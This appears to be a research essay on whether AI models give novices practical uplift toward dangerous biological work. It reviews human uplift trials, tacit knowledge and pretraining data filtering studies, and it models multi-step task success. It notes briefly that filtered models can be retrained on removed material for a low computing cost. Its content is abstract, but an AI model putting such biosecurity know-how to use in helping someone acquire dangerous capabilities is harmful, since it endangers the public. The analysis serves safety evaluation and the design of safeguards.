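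Trials with 2026 models have so far been small, and the participants have worked on paper. *Section 2*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a virology trial in which participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with that model and 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for Mythos Preview working as an agent. Anthropic reports that the newer Claude Mythos 5 helped chemists working outside their specialism on a planning exercise, but only seven people had the model and three did not. In another exercise, five teams used Mythos 5 to plan a biological scenario, and all five plans had critical gaps.

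Anthropic also ran an exercise that resembles Collins's imitation game. Small teams used Mythos 5 to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Three teams included a specialist in plant disease, and three had a general microbiologist instead. Two of the three generalist teams produced better plans than any of the specialist teams. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams and Mythos 5.1, the specialists did slightly better, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart.

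If specialists can't tell that an outsider wrote a plan, the model may have supplied some of what people usually learn by working in the field. But the generalists also had doctorates, and there were too few teams for a firm conclusion. The specialists also noticed a trade-off between resistance genes that the model had not pointed out. Such a gap may go unnoticed until someone tries to carry out the plan.

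Anthropic has long relied on written plans. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven AI developers and listed a human trial only for Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan. By early October 2026, no published trial appeared to have tested novices in a laboratory with 2026 models. OpenAI treats Astra as a high biological risk as a precaution and says further laboratory studies might change this. Models have clearly improved at answering questions since Hong and colleagues' trial, but nobody has shown how much more they now help a novice in a laboratory.

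### How to test the three kinds separately

Hong and colleagues varied only written advice. A trial that separated Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge would also have to vary hands-on practice and contact with an experienced group. Two levels of each factor would give eight groups, and every participant would contribute to all three comparisons. The task could be harmless, such as growing ordinary cells or baking bread, as long as it required some of each kind of knowledge.

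To test written advice, researchers would give some participants a standard textbook and others the same textbook plus the unpublished details that practitioners mention when questioned closely. If participants failed with the textbook alone but succeeded with the added details, the knowledge they had lacked was relational. In a further comparison, a model could replace the added details, provided the researchers knew which of them had been in its training text.

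To test the effect of practice, some participants would make a single attempt and others would practice for several weeks. Improvement over those weeks would be only partly somatic, because people also discover facts by trying things out. The researchers could check this by having a skilled technician follow each novice's instructions exactly, without adding anything. If the technician succeeded where the novice had failed, the novice had known what to do but lacked the skill to do it. In a similar trial in *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on biology tasks, a model wrote a procedure for assembling DNA and a liquid-handling robot carried it out successfully.

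To test the effect of contact, some participants would spend their practice time in a working laboratory. They would also pick up tips and see demonstrations, so a second group would get a complete transcript of what people in the laboratory said, and a third would get both the transcript and video. Any knowledge the transcript supplied would be relational. If the laboratory group still did better than the video group, the cause could be collective knowledge or the personal correction they received.

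A fixed standard of success would not distinguish these two. The participants should therefore also look at new results and predict whether the laboratory's members would accept them, repeat the experiment or abandon it. The members would decide separately, so that nobody could coach the participants on the answers. A language model could make the same predictions from the same information.

The trial would need a task of the right difficulty. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change in the success rate from p₁ to p₂, at the usual level of significance, the number of people needed on each side of a comparison is roughly

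7.8 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)².

Researchers would need about 350 people in each group to detect a rise from 6 to 12 per cent, which is near the rates at which people completed Hong and colleagues' core sequence. They would need about 160 in each group to detect a rise from 55 to 70 per cent, which is close to what Hong and colleagues saw in growing cells. Testing whether good advice reduces the practice someone needs would require even more people, because researchers would have to compare the effect of advice at different amounts of practice.

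## Which skills a pretraining filter can leave alone

The argument that a pretraining filter can spare text about a tacit skill has four premises:

1. A given skill consists of one kind of tacit knowledge.
2. A model cannot learn that kind from text.
3. A model cannot help a person acquire something that it has not learned itself.
4. A filter needs to remove only what a model can learn or pass on.

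If all four hold for some skill, it seems to follow that the filter can ignore text about that skill.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is rarely true, because most skills combine more than one kind of tacit knowledge. Sharpening a chisel, for example, takes both a trained hand to hold a steady angle and the knowledge that a worn stone becomes hollow and rounds the edge.

The first premise is hard to rescue by applying it to parts of a skill, because a filter removes text and one page often covers several parts. Advice on holding the angle may include a remark about flattening the stone. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) built a filter that can remove individual words and phrases from a page, but it still selects them by subject. They wanted their filter for medical text to catch the whole phrase "insert the catheter", which names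 both an object and a movement.

A model can learn relational knowledge from later write-ups, scattered fragments or general science. It is more plausible that a model can't learn collective knowledge from text, although it can often predict a group's judgements without belonging to the group. For somatic knowledge, a model can't learn the trained bodily response from text, but it can learn the cues, checks and corrections that people write down about the skill.

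Models can also learn things that hardly appear in their training text. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, learned some basic French even though it was trained on English documents that contained only a few French phrases.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measured a similar effect in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. A protein language model learns from the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins, much as a text model learns from sentences. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of different sizes with and without viral proteins in the training data, and tested how well they predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The improvement from the smallest model to the largest was 36 per cent as big for the filtered models as for the unfiltered ones. That estimate is uncertain (95 per cent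 interval 13 to 60), and the filter had left in related proteins from other organisms. Still, the filtered models evidently learned something about viral proteins from the remaining data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether language models can acquire dangerous abilities in this way, from harmless data that has passed a filter.

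The third premise fails because an adviser can guide practice without being able to do the work, as some sports coaches do. In the laboratory trial, the models could not handle cells, but more novices succeeded at growing them with a model than without one.

A model can also get information after pretraining, from a photograph, a document that a search tool finds, or a user's account of a failed attempt. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and filtered models did well when given the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with the same search tool could have found the document without a model, so the model may add little. This is a good argument when the document states the answer plainly, but a weaker one when someone has to combine several documents or apply one to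 an unfamiliar problem.

The questions were also meant to be trivial for a non-expert who had the abstract. So the result is good evidence that filtered models can still use what they read, but little evidence about whether they could work out what went wrong from a learner's incomplete report. A model with gaps in its background knowledge might do much worse at that.

The fourth premise is nearly true by definition, but it does not support the conclusion, because it concerns only what a model can learn or pass on. The conclusion covers all text about a skill, which usually contains more than the skill itself. A better conclusion would be that a filter can leave a text alone if learning from it would not make a model better at helping someone do or practise the task. A filter could normally leave alone a historian's remark that the anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk took five years to produce its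 weapon, but not a memoir that explained how the staff had solved their problems, even if much of their skill was manual.

### What filters have removed

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter meant to remove knowledge related to biological threats. A language model picked out specialist terms from about 15,000 scientific papers, and a second round of checking left 6,178 terms. The simplest filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms. In other versions, a small classifier reviewed the removed documents and put some back.

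The models answered questions from WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option questions that serves as a harmless proxy for knowledge about biological threats. The test excluded 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. On the remaining 868, the unfiltered model scored 43 per cent and the filtered models between 34 and 37 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent. In another version of the test, the models assessed each answer without seeing the others. The unfiltered model scored 36 per cent and the filtered models about 25 per cent, no better than guessing. Scores on a broad test of general knowledge fell by less than two percentage points.

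Anthropic found a smaller effect from filtering. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, one on the full text and one on text from which a classifier had removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced the score on WMDP questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. Chen and colleagues call this a 33 per cent reduction because it removes a third of the model's advantage over guessing. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points better than guessing, so we may learn little from this test about how the filter would affect a stronger model.

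Their comparison of classifiers is also a warning that accuracy on test documents may not predict how well a classifier filters real ones. The most accurate classifier was a large model that followed written instructions, but they had measured accuracy on test documents that another model had written. When they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly increased the score on dangerous questions. They suggest that real documents differ from the artificial ones and that harmful text is hard to define in instructions.

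Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping the rest of biology. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. An unfiltered model would need about 30 times less computing to predict medical text as well as their largest model when the filter removed whole documents, and more than 7,000 times less when it removed individual words and phrases. On two sets of medical examination questions, the filtered models did about as well as guessing.

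Filtering had a greater effect on larger models in this study, and Maiwald and colleagues found the same with proteins. This is encouraging, since leading models are far larger than any of those tested. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from examples a user supplies.

Someone who can alter a model's weights can also train it on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted this much better than models with safeguards added after pretraining, even after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that such a run costs only about $50 in computing, and that restoring their own largest protein model would cost at most about $80. Both figures assume the person already has suitable data, which may cost far more.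 Making the WMDP data and questions, for example, cost over $200,000.

This difficulty may be greater for relational knowledge, because people have never collected much of it in one place. Removing it could therefore be hard to undo, but the developer would first have to find the same scattered pieces.

### Whether the tests cover practical troubleshooting

These experiments mostly tested textbook facts and findings from scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues describe WMDP-Bio as covering historical, technical and tacit knowledge, but say that it measures factual knowledge and does not directly test what a model could do to help with misuse. Always choosing the longest answer would score 46 per cent on the full set. Chen and colleagues also used WMDP, and Maiwald and colleagues tested predictions about proteins.

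Rathi and Radford came closest to testing practical advice. They asked their models commonly searched health questions and had another language model judge the answers. Answers from models trained without medical words were about ten times less correct than those from the unfiltered model, while removing whole documents had a smaller effect. Some answers were fluent but false, such as one suggesting that dry lips could be a symptom of cancer. But these were requests for information, and none required the model to help someone through several failed attempts.

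A filter might affect troubleshooting more than factual questions, since a model that lacks the facts cannot reason from them. Or it might affect troubleshooting less, because useful advice often appears in documents about other subjects. For example, the left pedal of a bicycle has a reversed thread, so a beginner trying to remove it by turning it the usual way tightens it. A model that had never read about bicycles might still suggest a reversed thread, because some other machines have them.

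Bicycle repair would be a good subject for an experiment on filtering. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on the same text without documents about bicycles, then ask both to diagnose faults from beginners' descriptions. Many people write about bicycles online, so even a fairly small model should learn enough for the filter to make a measurable difference. The Virology Capabilities Test would be a poor choice, because a model with 6.9 billion parameters would probably do badly on it with or without filtering.

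The experiment should also record which parts of a repair the filtered model could still explain. Brent and McKelvey suggest that developers use benchmarks based on the structure of a task to decide what further training a model needs before release. Such benchmarks could also show where a filter had worked and where the model had used other text to make up for what was removed.

### When one step depends on bodily skill

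Suppose a task has six steps, and a person has to get all of them right. Five depend on know-how that experts have left unspoken, and the sixth depends on bodily skill. If success at one step has no bearing on success at another, the chance of completing the task is

P = b × p⁵,

where b is the chance of success at the bodily step and p is the chance at each of the others.

If b is 0.1 and p is 0.5, the person has a 0.3 per cent chance of completing the task. If a model supplies most of the unspoken know-how and raises p to 0.9, the chance rises to 5.9 per cent, although the model has not helped with the bodily step. Raising b from 0.1 to 0.5 with p still at 0.5 would increase the chance to only 1.6 per cent.

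The total chance of success cannot exceed 10 per cent while b is 0.1. The text about the other steps can still be harmful, because what the model learned from it makes success about 19 times as likely. That ratio is (0.9/0.5)⁵, which does not depend on how hard the bodily step is, as long as that step is possible.

The harder the bodily step, the less harm the text can do. If b, the chance of completing that step, were 0.001, the same advice would raise the overall chance of success from about 3 in 100,000 to 59 in 100,000. A developer might reasonably decide that such a small increase did not justify removing much useful science. However, these are the chances for one attempt, and people can try repeatedly. When the advice raises the chance from 0.3 to 5.9 per cent, the number of attempts needed for an even chance of at least one success falls from about 222 to about 12. People also improve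 with practice, so b may not stay low.

Real steps are rarely independent, and this can change the answer completely. In every case in the table, the average chance of success without help is still 0.5 at each of the five steps and 0.1 at the bodily step. The model then raises the chance at each of the five steps to 0.9.

| How the steps are related | Success without help | Success with help |
|---|---|---|
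| All six are independent | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| The five either all succeed or all fail, because they depend on the same piece of know-how | 5% | 9% |
| Only one person in ten can do the bodily step, and those people already have a 0.9 chance at each of the others | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Advice also shortens practice, which raises the bodily step to 0.3 | 0.3% | 17.7% |

In the third case, the model makes no difference. The only people it helps will fail at the bodily step anyway, and trained people already know what they could learn from it. This is the strongest case for leaving the text unfiltered, and it could apply to a craft whose practitioners acquire the hand skill and the know-how together. In the fourth case, the text is more dangerous than the simple calculation implies, because it also helps with the step that seemed to limit the danger.

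A developer who tests each step separately cannot tell the first three cases apart, because the averages match across all three, both with help and without it. Telling them apart requires following the same people through the whole task. Hong and colleagues did this with novices, but only nine completed the core sequence, too few to show how success at one step affected success at another.

Steps that work separately may also fail when combined. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ouagrham-Gormley notes that some agents in the American and Soviet programmes failed at intermediate stages of processing. She adds that export controls can force a covert group to buy from several suppliers whose products don't work well together. If the parts of the six-step task fitted together only one time in five, the success rate with help would fall from 5.9 to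 1.2 per cent.

She also argues that different forms of tacit knowledge reinforce one another, so losing one can cause even experts to fail. This is good reason to expect advice on a few steps to often achieve less than the formula predicts, but it does not show that the advice achieves nothing.

### What to remove, by kind of knowledge

The next table applies these results to text that could help with a dangerous task. The entries are judgements based on the evidence so far, and individual skills may be exceptions.

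| Kind of knowledge | What a model can learn | What it can pass on | What a filter can remove | Cost of removing too little | Cost of removing too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | Much of what people write down, and some of the rest by inference | Nearly everything it has learned, as plain statements | Documents clearly about the task, but few of the scattered pieces | A learner gets past an obstacle that stopped others | Laboratories lose help with ordinary problems |
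| Somatic | Cues, checks and corrections, but not the trained response | Advice that shortens practice | Guides to specialised techniques | A learner becomes competent sooner | Students and technicians lose advice on safe, careful work |
| Collective | Much of how a group talks and judges, if its members write about it | Predictions of what the group would accept | Records of a specialised group's discussions, but little of a field's general outlook | A learner has a better idea of which results to trust | The model understands less about how a whole science works |

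A developer may keep a text for either of two reasons. The text may not help anyone do the task, like a sociologist's argument that a skill is hard to pass on. Or it may help, but too many other people need the information for the developer to remove it. For example, hospitals and schools need general advice on keeping laboratory equipment clean every day. The developer should not describe this advice as harmless, because that could lead people to neglect other safeguards.

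Writing about a specialised technique needs a different decision. The need for hands-on training is a poor reason to keep a guide on how to practise the technique. The guide could save months for someone with the equipment and time to practise, though it may do little for anyone else. If few legitimate users need it, removing it does little harm.

Filters used so far do not make such fine distinctions. O'Brien and colleagues tested their list of terms on a set of biology papers and web pages. It caught 98 per cent of the documents they wanted to remove, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were on the unwanted subjects. In the main collection of about 410 million documents, the list flagged 8.4 per cent. When they had the classifier review these and removed only the ones it rated more likely than not to be unwanted, they removed 0.9 per cent of the collection. If the classifier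 was roughly right, about 30 million of the 35 million flagged documents were not on the unwanted subjects.

The filter's developers chose to remove too much so that they would miss as little as possible. Random samples of what a more cautious version removed include a news story about oil prices, an encyclopedia article about a basketball tournament cut short by the pandemic, and a forum question, with a helpful answer, about a common problem in sequencing genetic material from single cells. A model can easily do without the basketball article, but the forum answer is the sort of tacit laboratory knowledge that honest researchers want from a model, and it has no apparent connection to weapons.

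Developers could reduce this loss by offering two levels of access. Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one, which a developer could make by training the filtered model further on the missing material. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping dual-use information in a separate database that the model could consult only for trusted users. Either arrangement would let a developer filter more strictly, but someone would have to decide whom to trust, and students and researchers at small institutions might find it hard to qualify. Neither arrangement protects a complete model once its weights are public.

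Relational knowledge is probably the most important kind for a filter to remove, because a model can state it plainly and a learner can use it at once. It may also be the hardest to find. A tip that solves a practical problem may appear in a conversation about something else, with none of the specialist terms that a filter uses to identify scientific papers on dangerous subjects.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. Filtering worked well when they had labelled every Spanish story correctly, but quickly became less effective when they left even a small share unlabelled. Spanish stories share vocabulary and grammar, so each missed story teaches the model something about the others. Scattered tips may have less in common, in which case a missed one would teach the model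 less about the rest.

A second experiment tested two filters meant to remove biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. The first removed only biology articles, and the stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. To match an unfiltered model, the model trained with the first filter needed 85 million tokens of biology text, and the one trained with the stricter filter needed 92 million. By this measure, removing three more subjects achieved little, although facts that a model can infer from related subjects may matter more for practical problems than for predicting encyclopedia articles.

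Shilov and colleagues propose an alternative that does not require finding every unwanted document. During training, text labelled as unwanted changes only one small part of the network, which they delete afterwards. Unlabelled text on the same subject tends to affect the same part, so deleting that part also removes some of what the labels missed. In the Wikipedia experiment, this method removed more knowledge of biology than either filter for the same loss of other knowledge, but it made training about 6 per cent slower. They tested it on models with at most 254 million weights, and it may not work for a tip that looks nothing like the labelled text.

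To find such tips, a developer could start by asking people who have learned a similar but harmless technique what held them up and where they found the answer. If most of the answers came from general forums and unrelated manuals, a filter that searches by subject would miss them.
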